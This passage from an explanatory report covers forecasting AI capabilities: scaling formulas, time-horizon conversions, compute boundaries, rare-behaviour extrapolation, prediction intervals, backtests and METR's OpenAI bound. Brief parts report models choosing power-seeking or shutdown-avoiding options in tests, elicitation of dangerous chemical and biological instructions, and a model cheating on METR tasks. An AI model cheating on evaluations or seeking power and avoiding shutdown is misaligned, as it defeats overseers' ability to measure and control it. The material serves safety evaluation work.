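skill = α + β₁ ln N + β₂ ln D + β₃ ln N ln D

The three β values are the same for every family, and only α differs. α accounts for anything else that makes a family better or worse, such as the quality of its data. A forecaster can estimate it from a single small AI model. If a company's 8-billion-parameter model reasons better than expected from its size and training text, the forecast for the 70-billion-parameter version goes up by the same amount on the skill scale. Li and colleagues corrected heart disease risks for a patient's medical practice in much the same way. Ruan's equations also let the slope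 differ between families, which is more realistic but requires several AI models from each family.

With data on 30 families and 12 benchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues found three skills, which they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended heavily on both parameters and training text. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions greatly improved that skill but moderately reduced reasoning on average, so the team treated the fine-tuned versions as separate families with their own α. The method still usually needs results from at least one model in the family being predicted.

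The team also predicted an AI model's chance of success when it gets several attempts. If p is its chance of solving a problem once, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An AI model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A forecast of a dangerous capability should therefore include the number of attempts allowed.

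### From a capability index to a time horizon

The general score can also be a capability index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and showed how to convert its scores into time horizons. They used a scale on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They took the AI models that also had a METR time horizon, fitted a straight line to a random 60% of them and checked it on the rest:

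time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Here C is the index score. The formula gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

To forecast a future AI model, Ho and colleagues first extend the trend in the index. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By the formula, a rise of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the time horizon doubles roughly every four months. Small errors in the index become large errors in the time horizon. At 0.45 units a year the time horizon grows 5-fold annually, and at 0.67 units nearly 12-fold. After three years, the forecasts from these two rates differ by a factor of 11.

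The straight line is only an approximation. Nguyen and Fithian found in their reanalysis of time horizons that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. They replace the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that all AI models share. A forecaster who converts an index score into a time horizon with one constant slope will misjudge how much capability a given increase in time horizon requires.

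A single score also doesn't show which tasks each company's models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better on SWE-bench Verified than their index scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Someone forecasting the coding ability of the next Claude model should add the amount by which Claude models usually exceed the prediction, as Maia Polo and colleagues do with α.

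### The highest score that a given amount of compute allows

Sometimes the question is how capable an AI model could become with a certain amount of training compute, for example when a developer decides which training runs are small enough to exempt from testing. An average is little help with this, because people can fine-tune the same base model in many ways and some get far more out of it than others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimated a curve that 98% of AI models fall below at each level of compute. They used about 5,000 existing AI models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves, all on the same six benchmarks. The curve is again a sigmoid, with an adjustable floor y₀ and height L:

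q = y₀ + L·σ(a + bx)

Here x is the logarithm of the compute used to train the base model. To make the curve run near the top of the points and not through the middle, the team fitted it with the pinball loss, which penalises errors unequally. If u is the AI model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty is

0.98u if u is positive, and 0.02 × |u| if u is negative

An AI model above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much to the penalty as one the same distance below it. Raising the whole curve by a small amount reduces the penalty by 0.98 times that amount for each model above and increases it by 0.02 times that amount for each model below. These effects cancel when 2% of the models are above and 98% below, so the penalty is lowest there. In practice the team used a smooth version, (1/50) × ln(1 + e^(50u)) − 0.02u, which is nearly identical except near zero, where it rounds off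 the sharp corner.

At a training compute of 10²⁴ operations, the curve reached 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues describe the curve as a boundary for the AI models in their data, and a better training method could raise it. In a related analysis of AI models with 13 billion parameters, they estimated that the same 98% boundary rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems between the earliest and latest dates in their data, but only from 15% to 52% on a broad test of knowledge. A limit on compute that seems safe for one capability may thus become outdated much sooner for another.

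The curve does not give a 98% chance that a particular new AI model will score below it, because that would require the developer's methods to be a random draw from those in the data. Most of the AI models in the study came from a public leaderboard, where many people fine-tune other companies' models, and a leading company would probably do better than most of them. The method also needs a lot of data, because only one in 50 AI models with similar compute should score above the curve, but few frontier models have published compute figures.

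The study also found that base models already scored close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Developers who test a model before fine-tuning can therefore learn little from a low score about how well the finished model will reason.

### Smaller runs of the same recipe

A developer can predict how its AI model will perform by first training much smaller versions with the same methods, instead of comparing it with other companies' models. The best-known early example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It used the formula aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes.

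Loss does not directly show what an AI model can do, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from runs with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. Averaged over problems, its logarithm followed

−mean of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Suppose the left side is 2 for a small run, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of e^(−2), or 14%. If k is 0.1, a thousand times more compute halves the left side to 1 and raises the typical pass rate to 37%. Logarithms make the trend smoother, but they work only if every AI model solves every problem at least occasionally. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty.

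OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group of problems and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI added that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

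Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance extended the approach in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. They saw a problem with fitting one curve to a whole benchmark. Theory predicts how the average logarithm of the pass rate changes with compute, but a benchmark score is the average of the pass rates themselves. If an AI model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the average pass rate is 50%, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 30%. The gap between the two averages is small when problems are about equally hard.

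Xu and colleagues therefore ran small AI models many times on each problem, for example 100 times, and grouped problems whose pass rates rose in a similar way as the models grew. To each group they fitted

score = g + (1 − g)·e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

where g is the score from guessing and c limits how high the curve can go. They discarded groups in which larger models did no better, predicted the score on the remaining problems, and converted it to a score on the full benchmark with a curve based on AI models that had already taken it. For an AI model with 70 billion parameters, the predictions missed by 1.36 percentage points on average across eight benchmarks.

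This is accurate enough for most purposes, but if all the small versions fail at a task, which is where safety forecasts most need the method, their results contain no trend to extend. The conversion curve then has to fill in the missing problems using other AI models' results. The derivation of the formula also assumes that the AI model answers without reasoning first, but recent AI models usually do reason first. Small runs with the same initial training may also be of little use for predicting what later training will add.

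### Rare behaviours from a small number of queries

A developer can test a finished AI model directly, but usually on far fewer queries than users will send. A behaviour that never appears in a thousand tests may appear every day in a service with millions of users. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of how people will use a model become less informative for very rare events. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extrapolate from small tests to large numbers of queries.

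They start from the fact that an AI model can answer the same query differently each time. Every query therefore has an elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if no harmful answer has appeared yet. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ becomes a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is high. The riskiest of n queries is at about the level that a share of 1/n exceed. Setting ln(1/n) equal to aψ + b gives

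ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

where a is negative, so the score rises with n. The team fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Converted back to probabilities, this means that −ln p for the riskiest query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose −ln p is 16 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 8 for the riskiest of 1,000. The second query would produce the behaviour about once in 3,000 tries, so a developer that ran each query once would probably not see the behaviour. If −ln p keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, it is 4 for the riskiest of 10,000 and 2 for the riskiest of 100,000. That last query would produce the behaviour about 14% of the time.

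Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 AI-written queries for each substance. From tests with 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a computer can calculate without generating any text. In this comparison, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average miss was a factor of about 50, but many of the true probabilities were so small that even a large error made little practical difference.

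For comparison, the team fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The bell curve underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their own method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an AI model look safer than it is. The bell curve mostly reflects ordinary queries, which contain little information about the most dangerous ones.

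In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the team generated full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of them were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The same approach also worked for actions nobody had asked for. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions about, for instance, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of choosing whether to create new policies or analyse existing ones. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Forecasts matter most when no bad choice was likely in the small test, and in those cases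 the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

These forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and a popular service handles far more than that. They also rely on users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers. People who want to misuse an AI model will change their approach until something works, so the method probably underestimates the risk from them. Jones and colleagues did not give intervals for their forecasts, although they list doing so as a possible improvement.

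Later researchers have built on the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the risks of tested queries to estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. If a share r of queries exceeds that level, this chance is 1 − (1 − r)^n. For example, if one query in 10,000 exceeds it, a service that receives 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of getting at least one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the AI model itself so that a few tasks are enough to forecast its worst results accurately.

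### The interval for the trend and the interval for one AI model

A forecast also needs a range, which many forecasting methods do not provide. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier work, including that of Ruan and Maia Polo, gave only single values. It gives ranges for untested AI models in a family, such as a large Qwen 2 model when only Qwen 2 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters have results.

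Suppose n AI models have results y at dates x, and single results scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of s. The fitted line passes through the average date x̄ and the average result ȳ, so its height at a future date x₀ is ȳ plus the slope times (x₀ − x̄). Both parts contain some error. The average ȳ has a variance of s²/n. The slope has a variance of s²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from their average. An error in the slope matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks, so its variance is multiplied by (x₀ − x̄)². The two errors are uncorrelated, which means that their variances add up:

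standard error of the trend = s·√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

This describes how well the data locate the line. A new AI model will also deviate from the line by some amount of its own, just as the earlier ones did, which adds another s²:

standard error for one new AI model = s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

If the AI model belongs to a new family, the whole family may lie above or below the line. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine several studies of a treatment to predict its effect in a new study. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025) assumes that the true effect in each study, including the new one, is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance τ². Applying this assumption to AI models adds τ² to the variance of the prediction for one new model.

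For example, suppose nine AI models were released at evenly spaced dates, x = −4, −3 and so on up to 4, and the line predicts a time horizon of 10 hours for an AI model at x = 6, two steps after the last one. The scatter s is 0.3 in natural logarithms, so a typical AI model is about 35% above the line or 26% below it. The average date is 0 and Sxx is 60, so the sum under the root for the trend is 1/9 + 36/60 = 0.71. Its root is 0.84, and multiplying by s gives a standard error of 0.25. With nine points and two fitted numbers, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors in each direction, or 0.60. Since e^0.60 is about 1.8, the interval for the trend runs from 10 hours divided by 1.8 to 10 hours multiplied by 1.8, or about 5.5 to 18 hours.

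| Prediction for x = 6 | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend itself | 0.25 | 5.5 to 18 hours | 1.5% |
| One new AI model | 0.39 | 4 to 25 hours | 6% |
| One new AI model from a new family (τ = 0.4) | 0.56 | 2.7 to 38 hours | 13% |

If 20 hours were a capability threshold, a developer who used the interval for the trend would estimate the risk of crossing it at 1.5%. With the same data and central forecast, the risk for an AI model from a new family is almost nine times as high.

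If there were four AI models at each date instead of one, with the same scatter, the interval for the trend would narrow to 7.7 to 13 hours. The interval for one new AI model would still be 5.2 to 19 hours, and even unlimited data would only narrow it to about 5.6 to 18 hours.

A two-step forecast has to include the errors from both steps. In Ho's formula, an error of 0.1 in the index score changes the logarithm of the time horizon by 0.37, which is more than the scatter of 0.3 in the example. The forecaster then has to add the scatter of AI models around the formula.

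The hardest value to obtain is often τ. In the example, s measures only the scatter within families. If each of the nine AI models came from a different family, s would already include the differences between families, and adding τ² would count them twice. If all nine came from one family, the forecaster would have to estimate τ from other sources. The calculation also assumes that the new family is a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. That assumption may not hold for a company that has just changed how it trains its AI models, and the formula provides no way to calculate how much wider the interval should then be.

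## How accurate were such predictions on AI models left out of the fit?

The formulas for prediction intervals assume that new AI models will scatter around the trend as earlier ones did. Forecasters can check this assumption with backtests and by comparing prospective forecasts with the eventual results.

### A backtest on 38 AI models

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six forecasting methods on 38 AI models that had both an Elo rating and scores on a public leaderboard. Four of the leaderboard's six benchmarks tested instruction following, hard mathematics, graduate-level science and multistep reasoning, and the other two were broad collections of difficult tasks.

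The team sorted the AI models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. This procedure, called an expanding window, imitates real forecasting, in which a forecaster refits the curve as results arrive and has no access to later ones.

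The first test covered the step from a general measure to a benchmark score, and included all the AI models, not only the frontier. The error measure was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. The error was 14.6 percentage points for predictions from an AI model's release date, 10.2 from its training compute, 8.0 from its Elo rating and 6.8 from the principal component of its other benchmark scores. Using a finished AI model's scores on other benchmarks therefore more than halved the error of predicting from its release date alone.

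The team then tested the complete methods, which start from compute or date and must predict any general score they use. This time they counted only errors on frontier AI models.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

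Few AI models were on the frontier, and the team skipped any test group that had none, so one or two unusual results could change these numbers a lot. That may be why going through Elo improved the forecasts from date but made the forecasts from compute much worse. The 8.2-point error was the lowest of six noisy ones, so it is probably partly luck and a little optimistic for the next AI model. Some test periods were only two months long, and the team warned that it had little evidence about longer forecasts.

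How much an 8-point error matters depends on how close the forecast is to a threshold. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any AI model that scores at least 60% on some test, and its next model is forecast to score 50%. If errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the chance of reaching 60% is 11%. With a standard deviation of 19.7 points, it is 31%. To keep the chance below 5%, the forecast would have to be at least 13.5 points below the threshold in the first case and 32 points in the second.

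An error of 8 points can matter a lot near the bottom of the scale, where a forecast of 4% could mean that an AI model never succeeds or that it succeeds about one time in eight.

The average also combines benchmarks on which AI models' scores varied widely with others on which they barely varied. On the graduate-level science questions, every AI model in the team's data scored between 23% and 38%. A guess of 30% for every model would have been off by at most 8 points, so an 8-point error on that benchmark would show no forecasting skill.

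The mathematics scores look unreliable for another reason. Qwen2.5-72B, which had the highest Elo rating in the data, scored 1%, while its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, scored 38%. A drop that large probably comes from how the leaderboard read or graded the answers. Because the two-step methods fit their second curve to all AI models, a few scores like this can pull the curve down.

### The forecasts for January 2026

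Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future scores, which is a harder test. In February 2025 they predicted the best scores that AI agents would reach by January 2026 on the software benchmark SWE-benchVerified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. RE-Bench tests machine learning research engineering, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

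The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with little elicitation and 87% with much. The best result at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% in November 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*, so the higher forecast was about 6 points too high. That forecast was for the highest score by any AI model, and it would have been further off for other companies' latest models. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini* gives 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which are 9 and 11 points below the forecast.

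The forecast success rates on Cybench were 55% with little elicitation and 66% with a lot. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's testing, gives an average single-attempt success rate of 82% on 39 of the 40 challenges. The higher forecast was 16 percentage points too low.

These misses are easier to judge in months. The team expected Cybench scores to rise from 66% in January 2026 to 90% around December. An S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 82% in about July 2026, so Claude Opus 4.5 reached that score around seven months early. For SWE-bench Verified, the team expected 90% around March 2026. The same calculation puts 80.9% in early October 2025, so that result came nearly two months late. A developer who had planned its cyber safeguards around the Cybench forecast would have had over half a year less to prepare than it expected.

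The team also gave a 95% interval of April 2026 to April 2029 for when Cybench scores would reach 90%. Scores seem to have reached that level before the interval began. A page of results titled *Cybench* lists a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that AI model dates from February. Anthropic had by then cut the benchmark from 40 challenges to 35 because of infrastructure constraints. If Claude Opus 4.6 had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%, so it very likely, but not certainly, passed 90% on the full set.

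Dropping challenges can noticeably change a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 82% on the original 39 challenges and 89% on the 35 left after Anthropic removed four. Those scores correspond to about 32 and 31 successes, which is consistent with the model having failed nearly all of the four removed challenges.

The number of attempts matters even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of the Cybench challenges in one attempt, and Anthropic reports 76.5% when it had ten. This difference is as large as the error in the forecast. If the model had a 60% chance of solving each challenge on every independent attempt, it would have solved almost all of them within ten, so the remaining challenges must have been ones it could hardly ever solve. A forecast that leaves out the number of attempts or the set of tasks can look right or wrong depending on which published result someone compares it with.

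The forecast for RE-Bench was 0.73 with little elicitation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as better than the Gemini 2.5 models on this benchmark, but substantially below the level at which Google's safety policy calls for an alert. This does not show whether 0.73 was too high or too low. The forecasting team's 95% interval for reaching the expert score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that a date inside it would be weak evidence for the method.

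The forecasts for little elicitation were 27 points below Claude Opus 4.5's results on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. This comparison is unfair to the forecasts because they were for AI models run in the team's own simple scaffold, which allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models read and write), whereas developers choose whatever setup suits their AI model.

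Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because nearly all their data came from AI models that did not use extra computation to reason before answering. Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), attributes this view to only some of the team. The Cybench forecast did prove too conservative, but the higher forecast for SWE-bench Verified did not, even though reasoning AI models had become common by then.

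One likely reason for the difference is that the team could see less of the Cybench curve. Of the 16 AI models with a Cybench score in the team's own tests, 12 had solved four challenges or fewer, and the best had solved eight. With so many scores near zero, the data barely constrained how steeply the curve would rise. The team also noted that people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified, where the best public scaffold had already reached 62%. The SWE-bench Verified forecast had a different weakness. The team's curve could rise to 100%, so it will overshoot if some of the problems are faulty and real scores level off earlier.

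### Thousands of open-weight AI models

Two benchmarks and one date are too few to establish how often a method fails. Zhang and colleagues used much more data to test their curve, which 98% of AI models with a given training compute should score below. They sorted open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the others were the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the curve to the AI models from one period and counted how many from the next scored below it. They counted separately at different levels of compute so that too many high scores at one level could not cancel out too few at another.

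Across the six benchmarks and three pairs of periods, the share of AI models left out of the fit that fell below the curve differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The average difference was 1.8 points in the periods used for the fit, so the curve was almost as accurate over the next few months. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points.

These averages make the curve look more accurate than it is, because even a curve that is much too high can have at most 100% of AI models below it, an error of only 2 points. A boundary drawn at a score of 100% for every AI model would be uninformative, yet its coverage error would be exactly 2.0 points, lower than the fitted curve's.

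The team's other measure, the pinball loss, also penalizes a boundary that is set too high. It adds a small penalty for each AI model below the boundary, and the penalty grows with the distance. If the average score were 40%, a boundary at 100% would have an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. In the later periods, the fitted curve averaged a loss of 0.0049 and the flat line 0.0062, so knowing the compute reduced the loss by about a fifth.

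On four of the benchmarks, coverage stayed within 2 points of its target from one period to the next. Mathematics was the main exception, with too many new AI models exceeding its curve, especially in the earliest comparison. The same happened to a lesser extent with instruction following. When Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 further AI models, released up to March 2026, the curves from the leaderboard still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, but some AI models again exceeded the mathematics curve. The boundary for mathematics had moved up mainly at the high end of the compute range, where a developer of frontier AI models would most need the curve to hold.

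The team also avoided extrapolation, the hardest part of a frontier forecast, by scoring only AI models whose training compute was within the range already seen in the period used for the fit. When a company trains its largest AI model so far, the training compute is often outside that range, so the 2.2-point error does not apply. The error for such an AI model could be much larger, and it cannot be estimated from this backtest.

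Even within the range, many of the later AI models were fine-tuned from the same base models as earlier ones. A fine-tuned AI model is assigned the compute of its base model, so the 167 AI models based on Meta's Llama 3 8B in the first period and the 197 in the last all sit at the same point on the horizontal axis. The backtest therefore largely measured whether people had become better at fine-tuning familiar base models over a few months, and only partly whether the curve could predict new ones.

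The team found less encouraging results for frontier AI models. In data from Epoch AI, which include many closed AI models but far fewer results, scores on a demanding set of science questions rose clearly with training compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not.

### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than training loss

Training loss follows smooth curves over many orders of magnitude of compute, and OpenAI predicted it very accurately for GPT-4. Benchmark scores from the same AI models are much less regular. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the difference to how researchers score multiple-choice questions.

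Loss depends only on the probability that an AI model gives to the correct text. To score a multiple-choice question, researchers usually compare the probabilities of the listed answers and count the question as right if the correct answer has the highest. The result therefore also depends on how the AI model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. Suppose three AI models of increasing size answer the same question:

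| AI model | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Loss on the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | Right |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Right |

The loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, falls steadily. The result goes from right to wrong and back to right, because the medium AI model has learned to rule out two wrong answers but puts their probability on the third. The result is certain to be right only when the correct answer has more than half the probability. Below that, even a perfect forecast of the loss would not predict the result.

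Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the result on each question correlated with training compute, using twelve benchmarks and five families of AI models with up to 13 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed answers added up to 1, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

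These shifts need not cancel out over thousands of questions, because moving probability to the correct answer's closest rival can make the model's answer wrong, whereas moving the same amount between two unlikely answers has no effect on accuracy. Partial credit does not solve the problem either. The Brier score, which is based on the squared errors of the probabilities, also depends on the wrong answers, and it correlated with compute no better than the rescaled probabilities did.

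A forecaster could also try to predict the probability of each wrong answer. These probabilities tend to rise with that of the correct answer, perhaps because larger AI models are better at recognising plausible answers. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude among questions with the same probability for the correct answer. They left open whether anyone could extrapolate them accurately.

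This explanation covers only part of the problem. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified have no list of wrong answers, so the errors in the forecasts for January 2026 must have had other causes.

### How often is there a smooth trend?

Forecasters like to show benchmarks that improve smoothly with loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how common these are among 46 tasks from an earlier study of AI models trained at different scales. Scores on only 18 tasks (39%) followed the usual formula, in which performance is a straight-line function of transformed loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or improved in a sudden jump.

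Whether a task follows a predictable trend can depend on details of the experiment, so forecasters can't rely on a fixed list of well-behaved tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found clear differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores changed direction while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, one group's results seemed to have no trend because its AI models were too similar in loss. The trend appeared in the other group's results, which covered a wider range of losses. Forecasters who have only a few recent frontier AI models can easily miss a trend for the same reason.

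Comparing AI models from different developers is also difficult because researchers have to choose a text on which to measure every model's loss, and no text is obviously neutral. Lourie and colleagues tested how well AI models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions in a conversation. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the ranking reversed when they measured it on computer code.

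Lourie and colleagues relied on data from only two earlier projects and expect that better techniques may overcome some of these problems. Later work suggests when prediction is more likely to succeed. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that AI models with the same loss and the same initial training data have the same capabilities, even if their size and architecture differ. Better scoring rules also remove some, but not all, of the irregularity. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result by Krajewski and colleagues, in which benchmark accuracy followed simple curves in carefully controlled training runs.

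A developer that trains small and large versions on the same data can therefore expect better forecasts than an outsider who compares several companies' AI models. The developer loses some of this advantage whenever it changes the data for a new generation. These results also provide little evidence about what later training will add.

Predictions are also more accurate when performance is averaged over many tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that total performance on a large collection of tasks could be predicted from compute, but performance on single tasks could not. This is of limited use for dangerous capabilities, because developers often need to know about one particular skill, such as breaking into a network without help, and a model can be much better or worse at that skill than an accurate forecast of its average performance suggests.

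## What happened when forecasts for named AI models met the measurements?

The forecasts for January 2026 were for the best score by any AI model. Two later forecasts of the time horizon were more specific. In November 2025, METR set an upper bound on what OpenAI's AI models would reach by April 2026. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted the time horizon of a single Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, before METR had published a result for it. METR's later measurements are broadly consistent with both forecasts, but they would also have been consistent with much worse ones, because the strongest AI models have become so hard to measure.

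### An upper bound for OpenAI

METR made its forecast while evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It wanted to know whether models OpenAI might develop over the next six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire and defend the resources they would need to run independently of humans. Either could happen before a model was released, so METR tried to estimate an upper limit on the capabilities of any model OpenAI might have, including those in internal use.

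GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was on trend, between the values expected from doubling times of seven and four months. METR then extended the trend with a bootstrap, the resampling method that Riley and colleagues used for heart attack patients. Each resample of the data gave a new growth rate for OpenAI's AI models and a new time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Estimating both from the same resample matters because their errors are connected. For example, a selection of tasks that happens to suit recent AI models can raise both estimates.

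METR moved each starting point 60 days earlier because OpenAI might have had an equally capable AI model for some time before releasing this one. It then projected each time horizon forward at the growth rate from the same resample. For every future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

Rough arithmetic shows how cautious that is. April was about seven months after the starting point, 60 days before the November 19 release. In seven months, a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 9.1 hours if it doubled every four. To get near the bound, it would have to double every three months, reaching 13.6 hours, or start from a higher true value. From 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the interval, it would reach 13.1 hours by doubling every six months.

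METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours, which it considered too low for either danger. But the starting value depended on scoring decisions. METR counted 14 runs as failures because the AI model had cheated, and it kept seven tasks that it judged faulty on review. Reversing both decisions raises the time horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. If the whole projection rose in the same proportion, however, the bound would be about 26 hours.

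The forecast also applied only if there was no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms or increase in compute. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR had limited its forecast to improvements no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. It later considered this circular, since any larger improvement would fall outside the forecast. Specifying six months of development was better, but METR did not say how large a breakthrough had to be to count as exceptional, so if an AI model had exceeded the bound, someone could still have called it a trend break and kept trusting the method.

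METR relied on OpenAI for some of the evidence. For instance, OpenAI said that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the AI model's performance. METR did not verify these statements. It chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI had told it anything relevant, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour figure.

### What METR had measured by April 2026

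Donahue lists METR's results as they stood on March 21, 2026, including these:

| AI model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 3.7 hours | 2.3 to 6.6 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 3.7 hours | 2.3 to 6.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.2 to 14.4 hours |
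| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 5.8 hours | 3.2 to 14.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

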